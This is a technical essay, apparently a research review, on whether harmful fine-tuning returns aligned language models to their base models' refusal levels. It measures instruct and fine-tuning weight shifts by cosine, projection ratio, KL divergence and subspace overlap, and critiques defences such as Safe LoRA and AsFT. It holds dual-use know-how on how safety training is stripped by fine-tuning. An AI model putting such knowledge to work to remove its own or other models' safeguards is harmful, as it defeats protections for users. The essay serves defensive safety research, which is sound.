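Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that some base models refuse harmful requests, so a fall in refusals isn't necessarily a step towards the base model's level of safety. Du and colleagues followed up on that finding by giving three versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same 100 harmful prompts and counting answers that opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The base model refused 21% of them, an SFT version 99% and the instruct model 98%. The rate varies between base models, and the OLMo base model discussed earlier refused almost nothing.

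Given these numbers, a fine-tuned version of the Llama model that refused 60% of the prompts would have lost 38 of the 77 points that separate the instruct model from the base model, or about half. At 21%, it would have returned fully to the base model's rate. At 5%, it would have fallen below that rate, although anyone who assumed a base rate of zero would call this an incomplete return.

For example, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. This drop overshoots the base models' refusal rate if they refuse about as often as the Llama base model, but it could be a return to that rate if they are more like OLMo.

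#### Were they really base models?

One objection is that these "base" models had already seen assistants refuse. The web has contained chatbot conversations since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some developers add instruction data to pretraining on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) goes further by turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which a user asks for something dangerous and an assistant explains why it won't help. A base model trained on such dialogues has already had some safety training.

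But assistant text can't easily explain all the refusals. LLaMA 1 7B, one of the models Kissane and colleagues tested, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike a chatbot's long moral explanations. People often write online that they can't help or don't know how to do something, so ordinary human text may be enough to produce refusals like these.

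Seeing assistant text also doesn't necessarily make a model talk like an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that the OLMo base model gave almost no probability to the stock disclaimer that begins "As an AI language model, I don't have", even though the phrase appears in its roughly four trillion tokens of pretraining data. SFT on 0.65 billion tokens multiplied that probability by about 200. Yet the base model could play a chatbot that makes such denials when a story called for one. A base model's refusal rate therefore probably depends a lot on whether the prompt sets up a scene with an assistant in it, so I would treat any single figure for it, including the 21%, as rough.

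The objection matters for defining the base model, but the base level is above zero whichever side is right, so a model that returned to it would keep some of its safety. Pretraining can make that level quite high. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, but only 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two base models with safety reflections in their pretraining data. A model that fully returned to either of those two would still resist nearly all of these attacks.

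If assistant text did cause a base model's refusals, the instruct shift measured from that model is also too short, because part of the change happened during pretraining. Fine-tuning could then move the model back past its base version, towards what it would have been without any assistant text. The definition above would count this as overshoot, even though the model was only losing more of its assistant training.

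Base and instruct models may also refuse by different internal means. Du and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" for each model, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The two models' directions had very little in common. Adding the base model's direction to activations made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests, but the instruct model only 8%. A model that had reverted to the base model's way of refusing should therefore respond to that direction more strongly than the instruct model does. But the SFT version also responded strongly, refusing 85%, so we couldn't tell from this test alone how far back a model had gone.

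### What would separate the four accounts

The easiest improvement would be to run the base model through the same safety test as the other two, with the same prompts and judge. Without its score, nobody can tell whether later fine-tuning returned the model to the base model's level of safety or pushed it past that level. Researchers should run the test both with the chat template and on plain text, given how differently gpt-oss-20b-base behaves in the two.

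Return also predicts that traits unrelated to safety will move towards the base model along with refusals. *Story Imprinting* (2026) notes that base models have no default assistant persona, so its experimenters had to put example exchanges in the prompt to get one. If a fine-tuned model has stopped refusing but still answers a question without such examples as an assistant would, a full return is very unlikely. Testing whether its shift points partly towards the base model requires a direct measurement, such as cosine similarity.

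A fine-tuned model's ability to recognise harm is not enough to show suppression, because two studies cited in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* found that base models have that ability too. *Feature Drift* (2026) raises a similar problem for refusals. It found features in a base model that come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat version, where they help produce refusals. If safety training mostly connects parts that pretraining supplied, researchers would have to show that both the parts and their connections survived fine-tuning.

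Retraining speed could provide that evidence if there is something to compare it with. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with as few as ten safety examples, which looks like suppression. But a model that already knows how to hold a conversation might learn to refuse from ten examples even if it had never refused before. The same ten examples should therefore also be used to train the base model and, ideally, an assistant that never had safety training.

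## How to measure whether one shift reverses another

If one writes out a model's weights as a single long list of numbers, the model becomes a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Subtracting one model's list from another's gives a vector, which has a length and a direction. The instruct shift A and the fine-tuning shift F are

$$A = W_{\text{instruct}}-W_{\text{base}},\qquad F = W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{instruct}}.$$

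If fine-tuning took the model back towards its base version, F should point roughly opposite to A, so we compare F with −A.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* that moving a model's weights in the opposite direction to an earlier change can have a predictable effect on its behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a vector for toxicity. When they moved the original model in the opposite direction to this vector, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before. A random change of the same size left the share at 4.8%.

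### Direction and distance

The cosine similarity between F and −A measures how well the two directions agree:

$$\cos(F,-A)=\frac{-F\cdot A}{|F|\,|A|}.$$

The dot product F·A multiplies each entry of F by the matching entry of A and adds up the results. A cosine of 1 means fine-tuning moved the model straight back towards the base model, 0 means it moved at right angles to that line, and −1 means it moved directly away from the base model.

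The cosine doesn't depend on how far the model moved. For that, one needs the fraction of the way back:

$$r=\frac{-F\cdot A}{|A|^{2}}=\cos(F,-A)\,\frac{|F|}{|A|}.$$

At r = 0, the model has made no progress along the line back to the base model. At r = 1, it has moved the full distance along that line, and above 1 it has moved further. Even at r = 1, the model may still be far from the base model, because it may also have moved a long way perpendicular to the line.

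Return also requires the tuned model to end up closer to the base model. Its squared distance from the base model is |A + F|² = |A|² + 2F·A + |F|², which is smaller than the instruct model's |A|² exactly when

$$\cos(F,-A)>\frac{|F|}{2|A|}.$$

If A has length 10 and F has length 2, any cosine above 0.1 is enough to bring the model closer to its base version. If F is as long as A, the cosine has to exceed 0.5. A short fine-tuning run can therefore do this while covering very little of the way back. For example, with lengths of 10 and 2, a cosine of 0.15 gives an r of only 0.03.

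The same formulas work for activations. Researchers give all three models the same text, record the activations at one layer and position, and subtract. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for models before and after narrow fine-tuning, averaging the differences over the first few tokens of 10,000 pieces of ordinary pretraining text. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary".

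Narrow fine-tuning can add a fairly constant offset to a model's activations on any text, so an average F may be mostly that offset. To isolate changes that matter for refusals, researchers could measure F on harmful requests and subtract F on harmless ones, which would cancel what they share.

### Comparing outputs

For outputs, the natural test is whether the tuned model's probabilities are closer to the base model's than the instruct model's were:

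$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)\;<\;\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{instruct}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here x ranges over a set of prompts. For a model like gpt-oss-20b-base, the result could depend entirely on whether those prompts are plain text or dialogue.

This test also can't distinguish a model that has returned to the base model's behavior from one that has moved past it. In one Llama model, the base version refused 21% of harmful prompts and the instruct version refused 98%. If we count only whether each answer is a refusal, the instruct version's KL divergence from the base version is 1.44. A tuned model that refused only 5% would have a divergence of 0.10, so it would easily pass the test despite being less safe than the base model. Researchers should report the refusal rates alongside the divergence.

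In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use KL divergence to measure how far the fine-tuned model's answers to safety prompts have moved from the instruct model's answers, which they assume are ideal. This shows how much safety the model lost, but not whether it moved towards the base model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two properties, chat format and refusal, each measured on a scale. The base model is at (0, 0), the instruct model at (10, 3) and the tuned model at (10, −2). The shift from base to instruct is then A = (10, 3), and the shift from instruct to tuned is F = (0, −5), so F·A = −15. The length of A is √109, or about 10.4, and the length of F is 5.

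| | A | F | Cosine with −A | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes | (10, 3) | (0, −5) | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Chat format only | 10 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Refusal only | 3 | −5 | 1 | 1.67 |

When both axes are included, fine-tuning appears to have reversed 14% of the instruct shift, and the model's distance from the base model has fallen only slightly, from 10.4 to 10.2. Yet refusal has fallen from 3 to −2, which is below the base model's level. On the refusal axis alone, r is 1.67, which means that fine-tuning reversed the whole instruct shift and moved the model past the base model by another two thirds of that distance. A complete loss of safety can look like a small reversal because most of the instruct shift was unrelated to safety.

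A larger r doesn't necessarily mean a less safe model, either. A model at (5, 1.5) has moved exactly halfway back, with a cosine of 1 and an r of 0.5. It has kept half of its refusal, while the tuned model with an r of 0.14 has lost all of it.

The result also depends on the units. If one measured chat format on a scale with units ten times as large, A would be (1, 3), the cosine would rise to 0.95 and r to 1.5, although the models would be exactly the same. Weights have a similar problem, because the cosine counts a change of 0.01 in any weight equally, however much that weight affects behaviour. Springer and colleagues deal with this by approximating the loss of safety after a small change as

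$$\tfrac12\,F^{\top}G\,F,$$

where the matrix G (the Fisher information) measures how sharply the model's answers to safety prompts respond to movement in each direction. A short step in a sensitive direction can do more damage than a long one elsewhere. But F appears twice in the formula, so F and −F give the same value, and the formula can't show whether a change went towards the base model or away from it.

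Real models don't come with a known refusal axis, so researchers have to construct one. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained base models only on the safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with safe and unsafe answers, and used the resulting shift to represent safety. That shift could replace A in the formulas above. It probably reflects more than safety, though, because the training also teaches a base model to answer questions. Training another copy on harmless questions and subtracting its shift should remove some of the question-answering part.

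### Subspace overlap

Some studies compare the main directions of two changes rather than the changes themselves. Singular value decomposition writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$M=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to one input direction v_i, produces an output in one direction u_i, and has a strength σ_i. Ponkshe and colleagues keep the strongest pieces until these account for a chosen share of the sum of the σ_i². They then put the output directions of the pieces they kept into a matrix Q, one for each change, and calculate

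$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\|Q_A^{\top}Q_F\|^{2}}{\min(k_A,k_F)},$$

where k_A and k_F are the numbers of directions kept. The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction from A and every direction from F. The overlap is 0 if all the directions are at right angles, and 1 if one set lies entirely within the space that the other spans.

An overlap figure is hard to interpret without the overlap expected for random directions, which is max(k_A, k_F)/d, where d is the number of output dimensions. This baseline is already about 10% with 400 directions out of 4,096, and it approaches 100% as one keeps more directions.

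The overlap ignores sign, so a high value can't be used to tell whether fine-tuning reverses the alignment shift or reinforces it. Flipping every v_i and leaving the u_i unchanged turns A into −A, so both have the same output directions and the same overlap with F. Ponkshe and colleagues used −A in this comparison because undoing alignment acts as a harmful update, but A would have given identical numbers. In the worked example, a fine-tuning shift of (0, 5) would strengthen refusal and a shift of (0, −5) destroys it, yet both lie on the same line and so have the same overlap.

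A high overlap doesn't require the changes to be similar. Two changes can produce outputs in the same direction in response to completely different inputs, which gives an overlap of 1 and a cosine of 0. Overlap is more useful as evidence against a reversal. If F largely reversed A, the two would share their main directions, so an overlap no higher than chance counts against a large reversal.

A related measure, which Ponkshe and colleagues call the energy-kept ratio, is the share of F's squared length that lies along the main directions of A. It also ignores sign, because it squares each component of F.

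### Chance levels

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) worked out exactly how close in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the standard deviation is 0.016. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, where n is 4,096², it is 0.00024. A cosine of 0.01 is therefore within one standard deviation of 0 for the activations but about 41 standard deviations from 0 for the weight matrix.

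Picking the highest cosine from many comparisons raises the value expected by chance. Cai and colleagues' formula for the smallest angle gives a typical cosine of about 0.056 for the best-aligned pair among 100 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A researcher who searches many layers or models and reports the best match should compare it with a figure like this instead of 0.016, which is typical of a single random pair.

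Using the wrong n can change the conclusion. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of about 0.0006 between harmful fine-tuning shifts and the alignment direction in Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. It concludes that the harmful shifts are closer to right angles with the alignment direction than chance would produce. But a random baseline of 0.0085 corresponds to vectors with roughly 10,000 entries, far fewer than a full weight matrix has. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.0006 would be about two and a half times the spread of random cosines, slightly larger than chance would suggest. Even with the higher baseline, chance most often produces a cosine near 0, so such a value isn't evidence of a special relationship.

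Measurement noise can also produce a false reversal. The instruct model enters A with a plus sign and F with a minus sign, so an error in measuring it makes the two shifts look opposed. If the measurements of all three models were only independent noise of equal size, both the cosine and r would be about 0.5. This problem affects scores based on sampled answers and comparisons of models tested on different prompts. It matters little for weights, which are known exactly, or for activations on a fixed text, which are known almost exactly. Measuring the instruct model twice, and using one result for A and the other for F, removes this bias.

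### Why random directions are too weak a baseline

Beating the random baseline shows only that two changes have something in common, and any two fine-tuning runs on the same model probably do. Springer and colleagues prove that a random update in n dimensions would put only about d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions, which would make accidental damage to safety very unlikely. They say this reasoning fails because training produces structured updates, not random ones.

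*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 500 LoRA updates to Mistral-7B, each for a different task, and found that a few directions in each layer captured most of the variation among them. If two fine-tuning shifts lie within the same 100 directions but are otherwise unrelated, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, which is about 400 times the standard deviation for random directions in a full weight matrix. A cosine of 0.05, which would be extremely unlikely between random directions in the full matrix, would therefore be ordinary between two unrelated fine-tuning shifts.

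The cosine also depends on what the two rounds of training have in common. Ilharco and colleagues found that shifts for different image tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, with higher cosines between similar tasks, such as two that both involve reading digits. Instruct training and a later run on chat data both teach instruction following, which would tend to make F point along A. The cosine between F and −A could then be 0 or below even if the later run reversed the safety training.

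A matched benign fine-tuning run is a better baseline. It should start from the same instruct model and use the same training method, learning rate and number of steps, with examples of similar length and format, so that the harmful content is the only difference. If the harmful and benign runs both have a cosine of 0.02 with −A, the harmful content didn't cause the movement towards the base model. If the benign run has a cosine of −0.05 and the harmful run has 0, the harmful content pushed the model towards the base model, even though a cosine of 0 alone wouldn't show this. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) similarly includes a secure-code comparison for models trained on insecure code.

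Since benign data can weaken refusals too, researchers should measure the benign run's refusal rate along with its cosine. If the study is about the benign run, a suitable baseline is training on the same questions with the instruct model's own answers, which Fraser and colleagues found did much less damage. Repeating the harmful run with another random seed also helps. If the shifts from two runs on the same data have a cosine of only 0.4 with each other, neither is likely to match −A much better than that.

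### Testing a direction by intervening on it

Even with a good baseline, a cosine is only correlational evidence. Suppose F points partly towards the base model and the tuned model refuses less. The movement towards the base model may have reduced refusals, or it may only have weakened the chat format while another part of F reduced refusals. The cosine would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the model along the direction in question and measure how its behaviour changes.

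One way is to move the instruct model straight back towards the base model by setting its weights to W_instruct − tA and raising t from 0 to 1. Testing refusals at each step shows how much safety a pure reversal of that size would remove. In the worked example, t = 0.14 puts the model at about (8.6, 2.6). This lowers refusal by 0.4, while the real fine-tuning lowered it by 5, so the reversal accounts for less than a tenth of the loss. Effects in a real network don't add up this neatly, but a large gap would still be strong evidence for displacement.

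Another way is to block movement during fine-tuning in the direction that points back to earlier training, as *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* does. Compared with fine-tuning without the block, this lowered the cosine after 100 steps from 0.65 to −0.21 and the model's harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, and the model learned its new task almost as well. Movement in that direction therefore contributed to the harm, which the cosine alone couldn't establish. But merely removing the movement would have left the cosine near 0. The model seems to have moved somewhat in the opposite direction, which may explain part of the improvement.

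Experiments that block the rest of the shift are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that harmful answers fell when they penalised the part of each update at right angles to the alignment direction, whereas penalising the part along that direction didn't help. This suggests that movement at right angles causes the harm. However, when the cosine is as small as 0.0006, almost the whole update is at right angles, so the penalty holds back training in general. A fair control would be an equally strong penalty on the entire update.

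Researchers also need to check that a model trained with some activation directions blocked has still learned its task, since a model that learned nothing would keep its refusals too. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* blocks directions associated with misaligned concepts while models train on insecure code. Misalignment on general questions fell by a factor of 18 in one model and 6 in another, and both could still write insecure code, the task they were trained on.

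A test of reversal should also measure general ability, because a behavior can disappear when the model simply stops working. When Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 to do worse on toxic text, its toxic outputs fell to 0%, but it could no longer predict ordinary text.

A direction can detect a behaviour very reliably and still control only part of it. Syed found an activation direction that separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% success in four small models. Subtracting it reduced the spillover from the coding data by 21 to 51 points, depending on the model. Intervening on a direction can show that it contributes to a behaviour and roughly how much, but other directions may contribute too, and training may produce the behaviour another way if one direction is blocked.

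## What the comparison of weights shows

Three studies compare fine-tuning updates with the instruct shift, but they disagree about what that shift means. *Safe LoRA* treats an update as dangerous when it strays from the instruct shift. *AsFT* starts from a similar idea and keeps training close to the shift. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that the shift has no separate safety component for training to stay close to. The first two are versions of displacement, since they attribute the loss of safety to weights moving sideways from the instruct shift rather than back toward the base model.

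### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs no extra data or training. Let A be the instruct shift for one weight matrix and F the LoRA update to the same matrix. The repair replaces F with PF, where

$$P = A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

is meant to keep only the part of F that lies in the space spanned by A. It does this only in matrices where F and PF have a low cosine similarity, and leaves the other updates alone.

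Projection appears to work well in both tests. Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness from 1.06 to 4.66 on a 1-to-5 scale and lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 6.31 to 4.54. Projecting every update brought harmfulness back to 1.06 and MT-Bench to 6.34. In a more realistic test, the training data combined 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. Projecting 7 of the 64 updates cut harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.30 and lowered the summary score only from 50.7% to 49.8%, compared with 34% for the original model.

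The projection can't be doing what the hypothesis says. If A is a square matrix with an inverse, the formula for P simplifies to the identity matrix, so PF equals F. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues trained in Llama 2 are square, and an instruct shift probably uses nearly all the available directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that 97% of the singular values of one SFT update exceeded 1% of the largest. An exact projection should therefore have left the harmful model almost as harmful as before. Hsu and colleagues instead report a harmfulness of 1.18 after projection, perhaps because of rounding errors when inverting the matrix.

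Their default is a faster formula, which later work such as *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses:

$$C=\frac{AA^{\top}}{\|A\|}.$$

C multiplies the part of F along each output direction of A by σ²/‖A‖, where σ is the strength of A in that direction. This isn't a projection, which would keep some directions whole, remove the others, and not depend on the length of A. For a square matrix, the average multiplier is the typical size of an entry in A. If instruct training changed a typical weight by 0.001 in a square matrix with 4,096 rows, C would shrink F about a thousandfold on average. If the strongest direction of A holds 4.2% of its squared length, as in the SFT update just mentioned, even the part of F along that direction would shrink to about 17% of its size.

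Projecting an update may therefore nearly delete it, which would explain why the fully projected Llama 2 scored almost exactly like the untouched model on both tests. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are consistent with this. Harmful training raised its MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA reduced both its harmfulness and its MT-Bench score, which fell to 5.05.

Shrinking the update also explains another of Hsu and colleagues' results better than a real projection would. They rebuilt A using a harmfully fine-tuned model in place of the base model, and the repaired models were about equally safe. This version of A is a harmful update with its sign reversed, so a real projection onto it would keep the directions that harmful training uses, and much of the harm should have survived. The result therefore doesn't confirm return's prediction that the base model and the harmful model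 lie in the same direction from the instruct model.

The summarisation test is harder to dismiss, because the model kept what it had learned. If C nearly deletes an update, the test shows that a few matrices accounted for most of the harm and little of the summarising ability. It doesn't show that the instruct shift was needed to find or repair those matrices. To test that, Hsu and colleagues would have had to delete the same seven updates outright, and also try seven others.

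The rule that selects those updates also ignores their sign. The similarity between F and CF is never negative and is the same for F and −F. An update that exactly reversed the instruct shift would therefore score the same as one that reinforced it, so Safe LoRA can't be detecting a return to the base model.

Later tests mostly found a trade-off between safety and performance on the new task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that projecting fewer updates preserves performance but limits the gain in safety. *CSULoRA* (2026) warns that hard projection may discard everything in an update that lies outside the chosen space, so it shrinks that part rather than removing it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on four models. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, the safest version answered 49.7% of the problems correctly, against 68.5% with ordinary LoRA and 45.9% before fine-tuning,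 so it had lost most of what it learned. It gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time, against 5.1% for the original model. Deleting parts of the update wouldn't produce this improvement by itself. But this version was the safest of many checkpoints, so part of the difference may be luck.

The most accurate Safe LoRA version of the same model did better, with 67.8% correct and 3.2% harmful. But on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, Safe LoRA made answers less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA did. Safe LoRA can help, but its success is weak evidence for the hypothesis behind it.

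### AsFT

Yang and colleagues apply a constraint during training instead of repairing the model afterwards. AsFT adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|F_{\perp}\|^{2},$$

where F⊥ is the part of the update at right angles to the instruct shift and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples of sorting news stories by topic, and replaced some of these with harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of answers to new harmful requests that an automatic judge called unsafe.

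| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary training | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 24.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

At 10% harmful data, AsFT cut unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and kept accuracy on the news task at 84.3%, compared with 81.2% for Safe LoRA. With the same data, AsFT also cut unsafe answers from 73.6% to 15.2% in Llama-3-8B, from 49.2% to 5.2% in Qwen-2-7B and from 32.0% to 6.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

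#### Almost at right angles

The most direct evidence on whether fine-tuning returns the model toward its base is the cosine similarity between the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B and the shift from base model to assistant. It stayed between 0.00057 and 0.00073 whether the team trained on 10 examples or 500. If these values are signed, harmful training moved the model very slightly away from the base model. If they are absolute values, we can't tell whether it moved toward the base model or away from it.

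Either way, harmful training clearly didn't reverse the instruct shift as a whole, because the model barely moved along the line to the base model. Suppose the sign means that the model moved back towards the base model. If the fine-tuning shift was as long as the instruct shift, which is a generous assumption for a short LoRA run, the model would have gone 0.06% of the way back. Even with that sign, it would have ended up closer to the base model than it started only if the fine-tuning shift was less than about one eight-hundredth as long as the instruct shift.

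Yang and colleagues don't explain how they built their random baseline of about 0.0085, which, as noted earlier, is much too large for vectors with this many entries. Their baselines for six dataset sizes all lie between 0.008481 and 0.008491, whereas the cosine with a random direction would change in size and sign from one draw to the next. They may have averaged the absolute values of a great many cosines, each for a small piece of the model. Or they may have used only positive random numbers, which many software functions generate by default. Each cosine would then mostly reflect the average entry of the instruct shift, which is the same every time. Either way, 0.0085 is not the chance level for the comparison they made.

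They also trained on benign data, but they report cosines only for the harmful and random directions. Without a benign figure, we can't tell whether 0.0006 is specific to harmful training or typical of any LoRA run on this model.

#### The narrow safety basin

Yang and colleagues then moved each model's weights in different directions and measured how far they could move before the model became unsafe. Llama 2 stayed safe over 13 times as much movement along the instruct shift as along a harmful update. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They call this pattern a narrow safety basin, in which safety persists along the instruct shift but falls sharply when the weights move to either side of it.

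The comparison doesn't show that other directions across the corridor are dangerous. The harmful direction was chosen because it makes the model unsafe, so safety was bound to fall quickly along it. Nearly every direction in a space with billions of dimensions is roughly at right angles to the instruct shift, and most of them do little harm. Peng and colleagues' 2024 work on safety basins, which Yang and colleagues build on, found that models stay safe under moderate random changes. Nikkumbh and colleagues' random changes to Tiny Aya, described earlier, also had almost no effect.

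Moving a model's weights along the instruct shift must eventually become unsafe in one direction, because that direction leads back to the base model. The measure records only the largest safe distance in either direction, so a model that stayed safe over a long move away from the base model would score well even if a short move towards it stopped the model refusing harmful requests. Testing the effect of moving back towards the base model would require measuring the two directions separately.

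#### Direction or size?

Harmful updates are nearly at right angles to the instruct shift, so AsFT's penalty falls on almost the whole update. Its safety gains might therefore come from changing the update's direction or just from making it smaller.

How the projection is calculated makes little difference to this. Yang and colleagues define the projection with the same formula as Safe LoRA's exact version, which would leave nothing to penalise for an invertible square matrix. The penalty clearly had an effect, so they probably treated the instruct shift as one long vector or used Safe LoRA's faster formula. With either method, the penalty applies to nearly all of the update.

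Later fine-tuning caused almost no movement *along* the instruct shift, which also explains why penalising movement in that direction didn't help. The paper presents this result as evidence that direction matters.

Lisa, an earlier method that limits how far training moves the weights, is the paper's closest control for the size of the shift, although it also alternates between two kinds of training. One version of Lisa gave unsafe answers 5.6% of the time on a sentiment task and 16.0% on mathematics, compared with 6.0% and 14.4% for AsFT. Ordinary training gave about 50% on each. Limiting drift was thus about as effective as AsFT for safety on those two tasks. On the news task, AsFT gave far fewer unsafe answers (4.0% against 16.8%), and it was more accurate in mathematics (26.0% against 19.4%).

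Better evidence that direction matters comes from a variant of AsFT for models with no public base version. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions, then steers training at right angles to them. Over five dataset sizes, this lowered unsafe answers from an average of 14.8% to 9.0%, about half the main method's improvement. If the variant restricts only those directions, shrinking the whole update can't explain its gain. So direction probably matters to some extent, but the directions that matter in this variant are the harmful ones, and the instruct shift may contribute very little.

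### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption behind both methods, that the instruct shift contains directions specific to safety. They used the base and instruct versions of two Llama models and three Qwen models. They trained each instruct model on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture that was 20% harmful. They had GPT-4o-mini score answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and they measured usefulness by accuracy on school mathematics problems.

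Unlike most such studies, theirs also scored the base models. These are the results for the mixture, where a higher harm score is worse:

| Model | Harm: base | Harm: instruct | Harm: tuned | Maths: base | Maths: instruct | Maths: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.27 | 1.74 | 3.08 | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.13 | 2.80 | 3.60 | 3% | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.27 | 1.55 | 2.16 | 21% | 47% | 60% |
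| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.53 | 1.47 | 1.99 | 44% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90 | 1.30 | 1.96 | 69% | 74% | 81% |

All five models moved towards the base model's level of harm but further from its performance in mathematics. The improvement in mathematics came from the new data, so it doesn't prove that the rest of the instruct training survived, but it rules out a full return to the base model's behaviour. The largest Qwen model ended slightly above its base version's harm score. When trained only on harmful answers, it scored 2.12, which looks like a modest overshoot.

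#### Keeping the main directions

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions of the instruct shift. As controls, they did the same with directions picked at random from the instruct shift and with directions from a random matrix. The share of the update that remained was about the same in every case, for both harmful and mathematical training, so neither kind of training had concentrated its changes in the main directions of the instruct shift.

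Yet those directions had more effect on behaviour. For each model, the next table shows how much of the change in score survived when the team kept half of the available directions. (I calculated the percentages from the published scores, and the mathematics ones are rough because those scores are rounded.)

| Model | Maths gain, main directions | Maths gain, random matrix | Harm increase, main directions | Harm increase, random matrix |
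|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

In every model, the main directions preserved more of the mathematical ability and more of the harmfulness than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is learning. The advantage looks somewhat larger for harmfulness in most of the models, so "alike" may overstate the symmetry. That difference is a further problem for Safe LoRA. If staying close to the instruct shift protected safety, a true projection onto its main directions should have left models less harmful than a random projection of the same size, but it left them more harmful.

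#### Removing the main directions

The second experiment did the reverse. The team removed the part of the mixed-data update that lay along the instruct shift's main directions, to see whether this would eliminate the harm but preserve mathematical ability. Both fell as the team removed more directions. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced mathematical ability faster and harm at about the same rate.

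This is useful evidence about whether fine-tuning returns the model toward its base state. If the harm had come from reversing the main part of the instruct shift, removing movement in those directions should have reduced harm more than removing movement in random directions. It didn't, and it made the model worse at mathematics.

#### Comparing the updates with each other

The results so far could still mean that the safety directions were somewhere else. In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of three changes overlapped: the mathematics update, the harmful update and the instruct shift with its sign reversed. If harmful training undoes alignment, the last two should overlap the most. All the pairs overlapped more than random directions would, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped the most. The harmful update and the reversed instruct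 shift were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model.

Differences in training setup could explain part of this. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same training settings, whereas Meta and Alibaba produced the instruct shifts with their own recipes.

The team's second version of the experiment partly answers this objection. The team did its own safety training on base models, using only safe answers, then trained those models further on either mathematics or harmful data. The strongest overlap was now between the mathematics and safety updates, well above the overlap between the harmful and safety updates. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful training disrupts a dedicated safety subspace. But the harmful dataset was only a fifth the size of the mathematics one, and the model saw each example once, so the harmful update may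 have been noisier, which would lower its overlap with any other update.

The main results were the same when the team used DPO for the safety training of the smallest Llama model, and when they projected single layers of a small Qwen model. In the two Qwen models they checked, projection barely changed general knowledge scores or refusals of harmless requests, so the models hadn't become safer merely by breaking or refusing everything.

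### The same test on activations

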